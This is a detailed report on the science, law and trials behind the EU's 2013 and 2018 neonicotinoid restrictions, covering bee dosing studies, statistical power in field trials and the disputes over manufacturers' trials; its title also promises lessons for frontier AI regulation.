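# The EU neonicotinoid restrictions: regulating under contested science, and what the case suggests for frontier AI

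## What neonicotinoids are and how the EU decides which pesticides may be used

Neonicotinoids are a family of insecticides, chemically related to nicotine, that act on receptors in the insect nervous system. Bayer patented the first big commercial success, imidacloprid, in 1985, and by 2008 the family made up about a quarter of the world insecticide market. In 2013 the European Union restricted three of them, imidacloprid, clothianidin and thiamethoxam, because of the risk to bees, and in 2018 it banned all their outdoor uses. Scientists, manufacturers and governments disagreed about the evidence throughout. Governments considering restrictions on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also have to decide before the science is settled.

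### How the insecticides work

A nerve cell passes on its signal by releasing a chemical messenger, often acetylcholine, which crosses a narrow gap and binds to a receptor on the next cell. This opens a channel that lets ions in, and the next cell fires. An enzyme then breaks down the acetylcholine almost at once. Neonicotinoids bind to the same receptor and open the same channel, but the enzyme cannot break them down, so the cell keeps firing. At a high enough dose, the insect trembles, stops moving and dies.

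Older insecticides such as the organophosphates have a similar effect, but they work by disabling the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine. Humans have much the same enzyme, so these insecticides can also poison farm workers. Neonicotinoids were an attractive replacement because they bind far more tightly to insect receptors than to those of mammals. However, they also bind to the receptors of bees. Bees depend on acetylcholine for learning and navigation, so a dose too small to kill a bee may still affect how it behaves.

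The other attraction was that neonicotinoids are systemic. They dissolve in water, and the plant absorbs them and carries them into its tissues, including pollen and nectar. A seed company can therefore apply them as a coating on the seed before sowing. This seed treatment protects the seedling in its most vulnerable weeks, uses little insecticide per hectare and spares the farmer some spraying. By 2008 neonicotinoids accounted for 80% of seed-treatment sales worldwide. However, the farmer pays for protection before knowing whether the pest will appear. On American soybeans, the insecticide breaks down 35 to 42 days after planting, and the soybean aphid usually reaches damaging numbers only after that.

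Bees are exposed to the insecticide mainly through food. Pollen and nectar from a treated crop contain small amounts for as long as the crop flowers, and foragers carry both back to the colony, which stores them and feeds them to larvae. Dust can cause more acute harm. Seed drills that move the seed with air can rub off part of the insecticide coating and blow it onto nearby flowers. This killed millions of bees in Germany in 2008. Young plants, especially maize, also push drops of fluid out of their leaves, a process called guttation. The drops can contain far more insecticide than nectar does, but it is unclear how often bees drink them.

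### Hazard, exposure and risk

Much of the later dispute concerned the difference between hazard and risk, which everyday speech treats as synonyms. The General Court, which hears companies' challenges to EU decisions, defined both terms in its judgment of 17 May 2018 on the suits that Bayer and Syngenta had brought against the 2013 restrictions. In the text on the legal database BAILII, a hazard is any product or procedure capable of doing harm, and risk is the degree of probability that accepting its use will in fact do harm. Exposure, which connects the two, is the contact between the bee and the substance, measured as how much, how often and for how long. For example, a very poisonous chemical in a sealed greenhouse is a large hazard but poses only a small risk to bees outside.

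The usual measure of hazard is the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals in a test. For a honeybee that swallows imidacloprid, it is around four nanograms, or four billionths of a gram. Everyone accepted that insecticides can kill bees, but they disagreed about how much bees take in on real farmland and about sublethal effects, meaning harm short of death, such as failing to find the way home or producing fewer queens. An LD50 test cannot detect these effects because the experimenter only counts dead bees, normally over two to four days.

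EU assessors turned the LD50 into a screening rule called the hazard quotient:

hazard quotient = application rate (grams per hectare) ÷ LD50 (micrograms per bee)

A result above 50 bars authorisation unless further assessment clears the product. A spray of 50 grams per hectare with an LD50 of 0.004 micrograms scores 12,500, which is 250 times the limit. The rule suits sprays, which land on bees and flowers. But a seed coating goes into the soil and reaches bees weeks later, diluted, in nectar. Grams per hectare is a poor guide to that dose, whether the product passes or fails.

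A full risk assessment involves more than calculating a quotient. According to the BAILII text, assessors identify the hazard, determine how severe its effects are, estimate exposure, and combine these to estimate how likely and how bad the harm would be. Where data are poor, they may assume the worst case. In a 2000 policy paper, the European Commission, the EU's executive, conceded that combining such assumptions exaggerates the real risk, but defended the practice because it gives some assurance that the risk is not underestimated. A manufacturer and a beekeeper can agree that the practice exaggerates risk and still disagree about whether that is a fault.

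### From application to approval

The rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009), which took effect in June 2011. They split the work between two levels. The EU approves active substances, the ingredients that do the killing, and each member state then authorises the products that contain them. As adopted, the procedure runs like this:

1. The producer chooses a member state, the rapporteur, and sends it a dossier of studies meant to show that the substance meets the criteria for at least one representative use. The producer supplies the studies, and must add the peer-reviewed literature of the past ten years on side effects.
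2. The rapporteur has 45 days to check that the dossier is complete. It then has 12 months to draft an assessment, or up to 18 if it needs more data.
3. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) circulates the draft, takes comments for 60 days and reaches a conclusion within another 120, or 150 if it consults experts. It must use the guidance documents available at the time of application.
4. The Commission has six months to propose a regulation that approves the substance, with or without conditions, or refuses it.
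5. Representatives of the member states vote on the proposal by qualified majority, which today means 55% of the states with 65% of the EU's population. (In 2013 the states still had weighted votes.) If there is no such majority for or against, the Commission can take the text to an appeal committee of the same states, and if they deadlock again it may adopt the text itself.
6. The producer applies to the member states, which authorise or refuse each product.

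EFSA assesses risks but does not decide what farmers may use. The Commission has to weigh EFSA's conclusion together with "other factors legitimate to the matter". A first approval lasts at most ten years and a renewal at most 15. The Commission proposed changes to parts of this system on 16 December 2025, as part of a food-safety package. The package would amend ten regulations and two directives, according to the French Sénat's *L’Omnibus X sur la sécurité alimentaire* (2026).

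National governments have some freedom to restrict pesticides that the EU has approved. France has banned the neonicotinoid acetamiprid since 2018, although its EU approval runs until 2033 (Gutkind, 2026, *Emergency farm law adopted*). Governments have less freedom over treated seed. Under Article 49, a state may not prohibit treated seed if at least one other state has authorised the product for that use, so a government that withdrew a seed treatment could still see the same treated seed imported from another member state. In 2013 the Commission therefore banned the sale and sowing of the treated seed itself. The General Court of the European Union accepted this as the only way to give the restrictions practical effect, according to its press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018).

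### Who has to prove what

Three articles of the regulation come up again and again in the neonicotinoid dispute.

- Article 4 sets the approval criteria: in the light of current science, products containing the substance, used properly and under realistic conditions, must be expected to work, to do no harm to human or animal health and to have no unacceptable effect on the environment.
- Article 21 lets the Commission review an approval at any time, and obliges it to withdraw or amend the approval if it concludes that the substance no longer meets the criteria.
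- Article 53 lets a member state permit an otherwise unauthorised product for up to 120 days, for limited and controlled use, against a danger that it cannot contain by any other reasonable means.

A member state can grant the last of these permits, the emergency authorisation, without advance approval from Brussels. It only has to inform the Commission and the other governments. The Commission can ask EFSA for an opinion afterwards and forbid the state from repeating the authorisation, as it did with Romania and Lithuania in February 2020 (Agence Europe, *Bee-killing neonicotinoids*).

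An annex to the regulation introduced a criterion for honeybees. A substance qualifies only if its use leads to negligible exposure of honeybees, or has no unacceptable acute or chronic effects on the survival and development of the colony, taking into account larvae and behaviour. Including behaviour meant that the test covered sublethal effects. There was still much room to dispute which effects were unacceptable and when harm to individual bees became harm to the colony, since a hive can lose many foragers and recover. Bumblebees and solitary bees have no criterion of their own and come under the general protection of non-target species.

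A producer applying for approval has the burden of proving that its substance meets the criteria, so the Commission can refuse the substance without showing that it does harm. When the Commission reviews an approval before it expires, the burden moves to the Commission, which must show that the substance no longer meets the criteria. Bayer and Syngenta argued this at the hearings, and the General Court agreed.

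This did little to help the companies, because of what the court accepted as proof. According to the judgment on BAILII, the Commission needs only "solid and convincing evidence" that may reasonably raise doubts about whether the substance meets the criteria, even if that evidence leaves the scientific uncertainty unresolved. It can also succeed by showing that the law has become stricter since the first approval and that the old studies were too limited to reveal every risk to bees, for instance from a particular route of exposure. The three restricted substances fitted this description well because they had been approved under a 1991 directive that had no separate criterion for bees. The court insisted that none of this reverses the burden of proof, and formally that is right, since the Commission must still produce evidence, but in practice a company defending an old approval under a new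 standard is not much better off than one applying for the first time.

### The precautionary principle

Under Article 1, the regulation is based on the precautionary principle. In EU law, this principle allows authorities to take protective measures when it is scientifically uncertain whether a risk to health or the environment exists, or how large it is, without waiting until the reality and seriousness of that risk are fully apparent. They must also put the protection of health and the environment ahead of economic interests.

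The General Court spelled out the limits of the principle. A purely hypothetical risk does not justify a restriction. The data available when the authority acts must adequately support the concern, and scientific experts must assess the risk first, even if gaps in the data prevent a complete assessment. Lifting a restriction may not depend on proof of zero risk, because science cannot provide it. The measures must be proportionate, non-discriminatory, transparent and consistent with similar measures already taken. The authority must also compare the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing. The Commission skipped that comparison for another insecticide, fipronil, and lost most of that case on the same day it won against Bayer and Syngenta, according to the General Court's announcement.

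The court treated the question of how much risk is acceptable as a political choice, separate from the scientific assessment. Experts estimate the probability and severity of harm. The institutions then decide how much risk society should accept, and may consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm would be. Two governments could therefore agree with everything in an EFSA conclusion and still vote on opposite sides. Agence Europe's *Commission’s decision to restrict use of three bee-killing neonicotinoid pesticides was justified* reports that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the 2013 restrictions on precautionary grounds in May 2021.

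### Timeline, 1994 to December 2026

The most recent events are in France. The Constitutional Council blocked the return of acetamiprid (Leali, *France's top court blocks comeback of controversial insecticide*, 2025). A second law followed in July 2026, allowing the health agency Anses to permit acetamiprid and flupyradifurone, a newer relative, in exceptional cases (Gutkind). The Council ruled on this law on 14 August (LCP, *Fin de vie, loi agricole, réseaux sociaux…*) and let it stand (LCP, *Acétamipride*). In November a supervisory council backed flupyradifurone for sugar beet despite reservations from the research institute INRAE, according to the campaign group Générations Futures (*Betteraves sucrières*, 2026). Anses postponed its own decision on a beet insecticide until mid-January (Boursorama, *L'Anses rendra mi-janvier sa décision sur la réintroduction d'un insecticide*, 2026).

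| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1994 | French beekeepers report losses near sunflowers grown from imidacloprid-treated seed |
| January 1999 | France suspends imidacloprid seed treatment on sunflowers |
| 2004 | France suspends it on maize |
| 2005 | The EU approves its first neonicotinoid |
| Spring 2008 | Dust from clothianidin-treated maize seed kills bees in Germany |
| 21 October 2009 | Parliament and Council adopt Regulation 1107/2009 |
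| 14 June 2011 | The regulation takes effect, with its stricter bee criterion |
| 2012 | The Commission opens a review and asks EFSA for a new risk assessment |
| January 2013 | EFSA publishes its conclusions on the three substances |
| 29 April 2013 | Fifteen of 27 states back restrictions, eight oppose them and four abstain |
| 24 May 2013 | The Commission adopts the restrictions |
| 1 December 2013 | The ban on selling and sowing treated seed of the listed crops begins |
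| 28 February 2018 | EFSA concludes that most uses pose a risk to bees |
| 27 April 2018 | Member states vote for a ban on all outdoor use |
| 17 May 2018 | The General Court dismisses the suits by Bayer and Syngenta |
| 19 December 2018 | The last grace periods for outdoor use end |
| 3 February 2020 | The Commission bars Romania and Lithuania from repeating emergency authorisations |
| 6 May 2021 | The Court of Justice upholds the 2013 restrictions |
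| 19 January 2023 | The Court of Justice rules out emergency authorisations for seed treated with expressly banned substances |
| May 2023 | EFSA publishes its revised bee guidance |
| 7 August 2025 | France's Constitutional Council blocks the return of acetamiprid |
| 16 December 2025 | The Commission proposes its food-safety simplification package |
| July 2026 | France adopts a law allowing exceptional use of acetamiprid and flupyradifurone |
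| 14 August 2026 | The Constitutional Council lets that law stand |
| 24 November 2026 | The French supervisory council backs flupyradifurone for sugar beet |
| December 2026 | The Anses decision is pending, due in mid-January 2027 |

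## Laboratory and semi-field experiments that gave bees measured doses

Two papers published online in *Science* on 29 March 2012 made sublethal effects central to the European debate. Both reported semi-field experiments, in which researchers give bees a controlled dose and then let them live or forage outdoors. A French team fed honeybees thiamethoxam and counted how many returned to the hive, while a British team fed bumblebee colonies imidacloprid and counted the new queens they produced. By 3 April the Commission had asked EFSA whether bees on farms are exposed to such doses, according to EFSA's *Statement on the findings in recent studies investigating sub-lethal effects in bees* (2012).

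### Honeybees that did not come home

In *A common pesticide decreases foraging success and survival in honey bees* (2012), Mickaël Henry, of the French agricultural research institute INRA, and his colleagues glued microchips to 653 honeybee foragers and fitted the hive entrance with readers that logged every tagged bee passing through. The treated bees drank 1.34 nanograms of thiamethoxam in sugar solution, and the controls drank plain sugar solution. The team released both groups away from the hive and assumed that bees that went missing had died. Some foragers always go missing because of predators or the stress of handling, so the team counted only the extra losses among the treated bees compared with the controls.

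A bee that knows the ground should find its way home more easily. To test this, the team sowed a hectare of phacelia, a plant with bright blue pollen that grew nowhere else in the area, one kilometre from the hive. Any bee that came home carrying blue pollen must have flown that route at least once. When the team took these bees back to the phacelia and released them, the dose caused the loss of 10.2% of them. Among foragers carrying other pollen, released at six points on a circle one kilometre from the hive, the loss caused by the dose was 31.6%.

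Losses were smaller in two further trials, at 6.1% for bees that knew the field and had only 70 metres to fly, and 9.8% for bees released at scattered points around a hive in suburban Avignon. All four differences were statistically significant. The Avignon bees had much the same task as the bees in the trial with the 31.6% loss, but their loss rate was less than a third as high. The landscape or the colony could explain the gap, because the whole study used only three colonies and these two groups came from different ones.

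### From lost foragers to a forecast of decline

Homing is a practical measure of harm because it depends on orientation, memory, learning and flight muscles all at once and converts directly into a death rate, as Henry (2013) pointed out in *Assessing homing failure in honeybees exposed to pesticides*. A forager lives about six and a half days, so it has about a 15% chance of dying on an ordinary day. An extra 10% to 32% is a lot, but a colony replaces foragers all the time, so Henry's team wanted to know whether it could do so fast enough to make up for the extra deaths.

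For this it borrowed a population model from another research group. The model assumes that hardly any bees die inside the hive and that a colony fails when its death rate becomes unsustainable, as Guez (2013), in *Henry et al. (2012) homing failure formula, assumptions, and basic mathematics*, explained. One expression sets the supply of new workers:

new workers per day = L × N ÷ (N + w)

L is the maximum daily production, which depends on how many eggs the queen lays, and N is the number of adult bees. The constant w is the colony size at which production reaches half its maximum, so a high w means slow growth. Henry's team ran the model with 90% of foragers encountering treated oilseed rape each day for a month. The simulated colonies declined at all three laying rates tested, in the worst cases to 5,000 bees, about the lowest number that beekeepers usually see.

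The team had measurements for nearly every number in the model except w. James Cresswell, of the University of Exeter, and Helen Thompson, of a British government research agency, challenged Henry's value of 27,000 for w in *Comment on “A Common Pesticide Decreases Foraging Success and Survival”* (2012). They noted that, with this value, a healthy colony of 18,000 bees grows by only 11% in a month. In spring, when rape flowers, such a colony can grow by more than 40%, which implies a w of about 16,000. If L is 2,000, the change raises production from 800 new workers a day to about 1,060. With those extra bees, a colony whose poisoned foragers knew the landscape ended the month about as large as it began.

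Even with the new value of w, a colony whose foragers did not know the landscape shrank severely. Cresswell and Thompson set this case aside because the dose was a whole day's intake. They argued that a bee would take in that much only by returning repeatedly to the same field, and by then it would know the way. Their conclusion that collapse disappears therefore depends on this argument as well as on the new value of w.

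In *Response to Comment on “A Common Pesticide Decreases Foraging Success and Survival”*, Henry, Béguin and colleagues (2012) objected that the 40% figure seemed to come from three colonies. They re-estimated the model parameter w from 208 colonies they had monitored between 2008 and 2011, before thiamethoxam was used on local oilseed rape. These colonies grew by 12% to 19% over 30 days of the flowering season. With the matching values of w, between about 21,000 and 25,000, the model gave a decline of 22% to 29%, even at the lower homing loss of 10.2%. Henry's team also denied having predicted collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the original abstract's warning of losses "at levels that could put a colony at risk of collapse".

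Henry's team had much better data on w, at least for its own region. The disagreement was also narrower than it sounded because, as the team pointed out in its reply, the gap in growth between the exposed and unexposed colonies hardly changes with w and stays at about 45% of the starting size. The choice of w determines whether the exposed colony shrinks or merely fails to grow. Cresswell and Thompson advised regulators to be cautious with the model, and Henry's team agreed that it needed substantial improvement before anyone used it for risk assessment.

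### Bumblebee colonies with hardly any queens

Bumblebee colonies last a single year. Only the new queens survive the winter, and each may found a colony in spring, so a colony that raises no queens contributes little to the next generation. In *Neonicotinoid pesticide reduces bumble bee colony growth and queen production*, Whitehorn, O'Connor and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 75 colonies into three groups of 25. For two weeks in the laboratory, one group ate clean food, another ate pollen with 6 micrograms of imidacloprid per kilogram and sugar water with 0.7, and the third ate food with twice those concentrations. All the colonies then foraged outdoors for six weeks.

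By the end, the low-dose colonies were 8% lighter than the controls and the high-dose colonies 12% lighter. The difference in queens was far larger. The control colonies produced 13.7 on average, compared with 2.0 in the low-dose colonies (85% fewer) and 1.4 in the high-dose colonies (90% fewer). The control average has a standard error of 5.7, so a few prolific colonies must account for much of it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the often-quoted 85% is only a rough estimate of its size.

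An 8% loss of weight might prevent most queen production by pushing many colonies below the size they need to produce queens. Whitehorn's team suggested this explanation, citing a field study of a related species in which the six largest of 36 nests produced every queen. The team did not test it, and imidacloprid might instead harm reproduction directly.

In *Combined pesticide exposure severely affects individual- and colony-level traits in bees*, Gill, Ramos-Rodriguez and Raine (2012) looked more closely at what goes wrong inside a colony. They kept 40 young bumblebee colonies in nest boxes with a tube to the outdoors. For four weeks, ten colonies received sugar water containing 10 parts per billion of imidacloprid. Ten had to walk over paper sprayed with lambda-cyhalothrin, a common insecticide from a different family, to reach their sugar water. Ten were exposed to both insecticides,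 and ten to neither. The boxes contained no pollen, so the bees had to collect it outside.

Workers exposed to imidacloprid brought back pollen from 59% of their trips, against 82% for the controls. Their colonies sent out more foragers, and more of these got lost (30% of all workers, against 20% in the control colonies). With fewer bees at home and less pollen coming in, the exposed colonies raised 27% fewer workers.

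Colonies exposed to both insecticides lost 69% of their workers to death or disappearance, compared with 30% in the controls, 41% with imidacloprid alone and 51% with lambda-cyhalothrin alone. The increase over the controls was slightly larger than the two separate increases added together, but the margins of error are too wide to show that one insecticide makes the other more harmful. Two of these ten colonies failed, one after three days. Bees on farmland often encounter several pesticides at once, so the combined loss matters even if the two effects simply add up.

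### What counts as a realistic dose

All three teams said their doses were field-realistic, or close to it, meaning that bees would meet them in treated farmland. But Carreck and Ratnieks (2014), in *The dose makes the poison*, reviewed the concentration of insecticide in the food, the duration of exposure and the bees' choice of other food, and concluded that many laboratory studies had probably overestimated all three. This criticism applies to the three 2012 experiments to very different degrees.

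Henry's sugar solution had more than thirty times the concentration of average nectar from treated crops, but the drop was tiny. The team based the dose on how much a forager would swallow in a day from nectar with an average residue of 1.85 micrograms per kilogram. That residue is well within the range of medians, from under 0.5 to 4, in *A Four-Year Field Program Investigating Long-Term Effects of Repeated Exposure* (2013), which Syngenta funded.

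The better objection is that the bees swallowed a day's intake at once, whereas in the field they would break some of it down between visits to flowers. Carreck and Ratnieks compared this to drinking the same volume of whisky in one hour rather than over 24, according to *'The dose makes the poison'*, a summary by the NFU, a British farmers' union that was campaigning against the restrictions. Henry's team acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether a single dose exaggerates the harm.

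In a later homing test, reported in *Correlation Between Increased Homing Flight Duration and Altered Gene Expression* (2021), 1.5 nanograms of thiamethoxam clearly reduced the number of bees that returned, but 1.0 nanogram did not. Henry's dose of 1.34 nanograms falls between the two, so a slightly lower dose might have produced no measurable loss. But the highest nectar residue in EFSA's collection was 2.8 times the average Henry used, which would bring a day's intake to nearly 4 nanograms.

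Gill's dose is the hardest to defend. Defra, the British environment ministry, calculated in *An assessment of key evidence about Neonicotinoids and bees* (2013) that the sugar water was about six times as concentrated as nectar from treated crops, and that each worker may have taken in seven times Henry's daily dose. Gill's team had itself put the dose at the high end of what bees might find in the field.

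Whitehorn's concentrations were more realistic. *Low dose of neonicotinoid insecticide reduces foraging motivation of bumblebees* (2018) reports that the average maximum residue across 20 published studies was about 2 parts per billion in nectar and 6 in pollen. Whitehorn's low dose was 0.7 and 6, respectively. But nobody measured how much the colonies ate, and Defra argued that bees with unlimited syrup eat more than they would in the wild. *Three years of banning neonicotinoid insecticides based on sub‐lethal effects* (2017) makes the more general point that a realistic concentration is still a worst-case dose if the volume is large enough. Whitehorn's team had anticipated the objection, noting that oilseed rape flowers for three to four weeks and the colonies had eaten treated food for only two.

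Those colonies also had no other food. In the government's bumblebee trial, which Thompson led, rape supplied less than 26% of the pollen that bees collected, even beside rape fields. This is strong evidence that bees do not feed only on rape, though the figure does not cover nectar. Other flowers can also contain residues, and Whitehorn's team cited levels of up to 9 micrograms per kilogram in wildflowers near treated crops.

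Researchers responded to the criticism by testing lower doses. In the 2018 experiment, bumblebees foraged less on nectar with only 1 part per billion of imidacloprid and no insecticide in their pollen. *The environmental risks of neonicotinoid pesticides* (Wood and Goulson, 2017) describes an experiment in which small groups of bumblebee workers ate less when their food contained 1 part per billion of thiamethoxam, but laid fewer eggs only at 10. The critics were right that many early doses were too high, but bees do change their feeding and foraging at doses they can encounter on farmland. The evidence that such doses reduce reproduction was more limited, and the most important part of it was Whitehorn's result on queens.

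### Why the approval tests missed these effects

Regulators had required tests on bees for years. *Bees and pesticide regulation* (Sgolastra, Medrzycki and colleagues, 2020) describes the scheme that the European plant protection organisation published in 1999. It begins with short laboratory tests that estimate the LD50 for honeybees. Products that prove toxic go on to tests in enclosures and then in open fields.

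The laboratory tests lasted at most four days, too short to detect the effect Gill found, because the colonies exposed to imidacloprid took two weeks to fall measurably behind in producing workers. A bumblebee worker takes about 22 days to develop from egg to adult, so an early count of dead adults cannot show damage to the brood. The scheme, like the hazard quotient, also suited sprays better than seed treatments, because it assumed that bees come into contact with the product only on the treated crop and around the time of application.

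Sgolastra and colleagues add that a product that kills few bees in the laboratory never reaches the later tests, which might reveal sublethal effects. This gap does little to explain how the three restricted substances passed testing, since a few nanograms of any of them will kill a honeybee. Their criticism of the later tests explains more. Honeybees in enclosures lay fewer eggs and forage less. In open country, they range so widely that many never visit the treated plot, and bees from the control hives may visit it instead. These problems all make a harmful product look safer.

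The scheme tested only honeybees, and this had a similar effect. Honeybees' large colonies can lose many workers and recover, and limited data suggest that other bees are more sensitive to neonicotinoids.

### From individual bees to populations

Dosing experiments are good at establishing cause because the researchers decide which bees get the insecticide and keep the others in the same conditions. A difference larger than chance would produce must therefore come from the dose. But the researchers also choose the size of the dose, so a regulator cannot use the 31.6% and 85% figures to work out how many colonies meet such a dose in an ordinary spring. That requires residue measurements and records of where bees feed.

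These experiments also can't settle whether colonies make up for their losses. Laycock and Cresswell (2013), in *Repression and Recuperation of Brood Production in Bombus terrestris Bumble Bees*, found that two weeks on 10 parts per billion of imidacloprid sharply reduced a colony's brood, and that production could recover once the bees returned to clean food. Whitehorn's colonies had six weeks without dosed food and still raised few queens, so a recovery in brood may come too late in the season to help.

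*Reconciling laboratory and field assessments of neonicotinoid toxicity to honeybees* (2015), a later field study by Henry's own group, found that honeybee foragers disappeared faster near thiamethoxam-treated fields, but it also found evidence that their colonies compensated for the loss. Most of the world's more than 20,000 bee species are solitary, however. When a solitary female fails to find her way back to the nest, there are no workers to take over her brood.

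## Field trials by manufacturers and by independent scientists

In a field trial, researchers place some colonies beside a crop grown from treated seed and others beside an untreated crop, and let the bees forage freely. The researchers don't have to decide what dose is realistic, because the bees collect it themselves, and a colony can replace the foragers it loses. Critics of the dosing experiments therefore give field trials great weight. *Balancing Control and Complexity in Field Studies of Neonicotinoids* describes how American regulators and university bee scientists also looked to field trials for more definitive evidence and considered laboratory results suggestive at best.

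But researchers lose control over much of what happens to the bees. Bees fly for kilometres, so the fields have to be far apart, and no two fields have the same soil, weather, wildflowers or bee diseases. With only a few fields, researchers can easily mistake these differences for an effect of the insecticide, or miss a real effect because of them.

### How many fields a trial needs

Suppose that an insecticide makes colonies 7% smaller on average. Colonies at two untreated fields can easily differ by more than that, so researchers can detect the loss only by averaging over many fields. The chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists, is its statistical power. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of fields they need is then roughly:

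fields per arm ≈ 2 × 7.84 × (variation ÷ effect)²

An arm is a group of fields with the same treatment. Variation is the standard deviation between fields within an arm, and effect is the loss the researchers want to detect. Both are percentages of the average colony. The 7.84 is the square of 2.8, which is 1.96 (for the 5% risk of a false alarm) plus 0.84 (for the 80% power). The 2 accounts for uncertainty in both the treated and the untreated average.

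If the variation is 15%, a figure chosen only for illustration, researchers need 2 × 7.84 × (15 ÷ 7)², or about 72 fields per arm, to detect a 7% loss. They need only about 10 to detect a 19% loss. With five fields per arm, they can reliably detect only losses of 27% or more. The real threshold is higher, because the formula treats the variation as known, and a team with five fields per arm has to estimate it from those fields.

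Adding hives at each field strengthens a trial much less than adding fields does. Six colonies beside the same field share its weather, flowers and diseases, so they are not six independent tests of the insecticide.

Woodcock, Heard and colleagues (2016), in *Replication, effect sizes and identifying the biological impacts of pesticides on bees*, did a similar calculation with real honeybee data from a Swedish trial. They found that a trial needs 68 fields per arm to detect a 7% change in colony size, the standard EFSA had set, but only 13 for a 15% change and seven for a 20% change. At €75,700 per site, a trial with 68 fields per arm would cost €10.3 million a year. They thought EFSA should justify the 7% figure with experiments or simulations, and that a less demanding target would free money for longer trials. One model suggested harm to honeybee colonies might take five years to become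 detectable.

Few trials come close to these numbers. Woodcock and colleagues cite a 2011 review by Cresswell, which found that only one of four field or semi-field experiments on honeybees had enough replication to detect a change smaller than 33%. *Honey Bee Colony Health in Thiamethoxam‐Treated Sugar Beet Fields* (2025) also acknowledges limited replication. It reports no consistent harm, but a late-season decline in adult bees at one site.

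A finding of no effect in a few fields is therefore weak evidence of safety. With five fields per arm and 15% variation, a trial has about an 18% chance of detecting a 10% loss of bees. It would find no significant effect 82% of the time if the insecticide reduced colonies by 10%, and 95% of the time if the insecticide were harmless. Because these figures are so close, the result is only slight evidence against a loss of that size, though it is stronger evidence against very large losses.

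### The manufacturers' honeybee trials

Christopher Cutler and Cynthia Scott-Dupree, two Canadian university scientists, led two Bayer-funded trials of clothianidin on canola, a type of oilseed rape. According to *Review of field and monitoring studies*, in the 2007 trial they put four honeybee colonies in each of four treated and four untreated one-hectare fields and followed the colonies for 130 days. They found no differences in bee deaths, worker lifespan or brood, and no significant difference in honey yield. However, some bees foraged in both treated and untreated fields.

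Cutler, Scott-Dupree and colleagues (2014), in *A large-scale field study examining effects of exposure to clothianidin seed-treated canola*, tried to prevent this by keeping the fields at least ten kilometres apart. They planted five treated and five untreated two-hectare fields in Ontario and put four colonies in the middle of each for two weeks of flowering. They then moved the colonies to an apiary away from treated crops. The bees did use the fields, since canola supplied 88% of the pollen they collected in the first week. The team found no significant effect on any measure of colony health. Over the winter, seven of 19 control colonies died, compared with five of 19 from the treated fields.

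The control bees were also exposed to some clothianidin, perhaps because they foraged elsewhere as the canola stopped flowering. Their pollen contained 0.24 parts per billion on average, compared with 0.84 in the treated group. The team conceded that this exposure made the results inconclusive, but still judged the risk to be low.

Cutler's team correctly treated each field rather than each hive as one data point, so its figures fit the formula above. Honey yields varied between fields by about 27% of the average. With five fields per arm, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 47% or more. In spring, the surviving colonies from treated fields had 15% fewer adult bees than the controls (6,834 against 8,069), but these counts varied between fields by more than half the average. The shortfall could easily be due to chance, and the trial was far too small to determine whether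 it was.

Syngenta's trial in France lasted longer but had even fewer fields. According to *A Four-Year Field Program Investigating Long-Term Effects of Repeated Exposure*, it covered two sites with oilseed rape and three with maize. Each site had one field treated with thiamethoxam and one untreated field about two kilometres away, with six colonies beside each field. Each year for four years, the colonies spent the flowering period of 5 to 23 days beside the crop and the rest of the time in woodland. The company's scientists and their contractors compared graphs of bee deaths, colony size, brood and weight, judged the two groups similar and concluded that the risk was low.

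They ran no statistical test because, they explained, an analysis of so few fields could detect only very large effects and might mislead readers. They also noted that the European test guideline described proper replication as desirable but impractical, because the fields had to be so far apart.

Hoppe, Safer and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of a neonicotinoid pesticide on honey bee colonies*, criticized almost every part of the trial. Some of their points were weak. They objected that Syngenta had coated the seed with thiamethoxam alone, although the original paper lists two fungicides in the coating. They also stressed that 70% of the colonies died during the trial. Campbell, Coulson and colleagues (2015), in *Authors’ response on Hoppe et al. (2015)*, replied that this was the total over four years, and that annual losses were 14.8% in the treated group and 16% in the controls.

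The two sides also disagreed about exposure. Hoppe's team noted that the oilseed rape received only 30% of the highest approved amount of thiamethoxam per hectare. Campbell's team answered that residues in nectar depend on the amount per seed, and that the higher figures reflected outdated sowing densities. It also answered the complaint that a few weeks of exposure was unrealistic, saying that the colonies had stayed for the entire flowering period. That is a good answer to the question of whether nectar and pollen from one crop harm bees, but it does not cover colonies that spend the whole season among treated crops and contaminated wildflowers.

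Hoppe's team also criticised the peer review, reporting that one referee had exchanged emails with the trial's authors during the review and later joined Syngenta. Campbell's team replied that five referees and an academic editor had assessed the paper, and that the journal had reviewed it again after publication. They did not address the allegation about this referee.

The most damaging criticism came from three statisticians at the University of St Andrews, who obtained the raw data from Syngenta. In *An experiment on the impact of a neonicotinoid pesticide on honeybees*, Schick, Greenwood and Buckland (2017) estimated the effects of the treatment with confidence intervals, the ranges of effects compatible with the data. For oilseed rape, 25 of the 32 estimates were within 10% of zero, but 30 of the 32 intervals included losses of more than 20%, and 28 included gains of more than 20%. It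 was therefore impossible to tell from the data whether the treatment was harmless, seriously harmful or even beneficial.

Replying for Syngenta in *Authors response on Schick et al. 2017*, Campbell, Coulson and Ward (2017) argued that there were also too few data points to support the statisticians' analysis. If so, there were too few to support a conclusion drawn from looking at graphs. The company's scientists added that they had also relied on other evidence, including the low residues. They calculated that a bee feeding on nectar from the treated crop would take in at most 1.4% of the acute lethal dose in a day. That is a reasonable argument against mass poisoning, but it is based on residue measurements, not on the comparison of colonies, and it does not rule out sublethal effects.

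### The British government's bumblebee trial

Whitehorn's finding that imidacloprid cut queen production by 85% prompted the British government to commission a field test. Thompson's team at the Food and Environment Research Agency (Fera) placed 20 bumblebee colonies beside each of three oilseed rape fields in northern England. One field was grown from seed treated with clothianidin, one from seed treated with imidacloprid and one from seed without neonicotinoids. In March 2013, the team reported no conclusive evidence of major effects on the colonies. The environment secretary, Owen Paterson, used the trial to justify Britain's vote against the EU restrictions the following month, according to Farmers Weekly's *UK bee risk field study flawed, EFSA says*.

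With only one field per treatment, the trial could not separate the effect of an insecticide from other differences between the fields. For example, the colonies beside the imidacloprid field were placed there 13 days later than the others and started with an average of 16 workers, compared with 21 and 24 at the other two fields. They gained less weight, but this could have had many causes.

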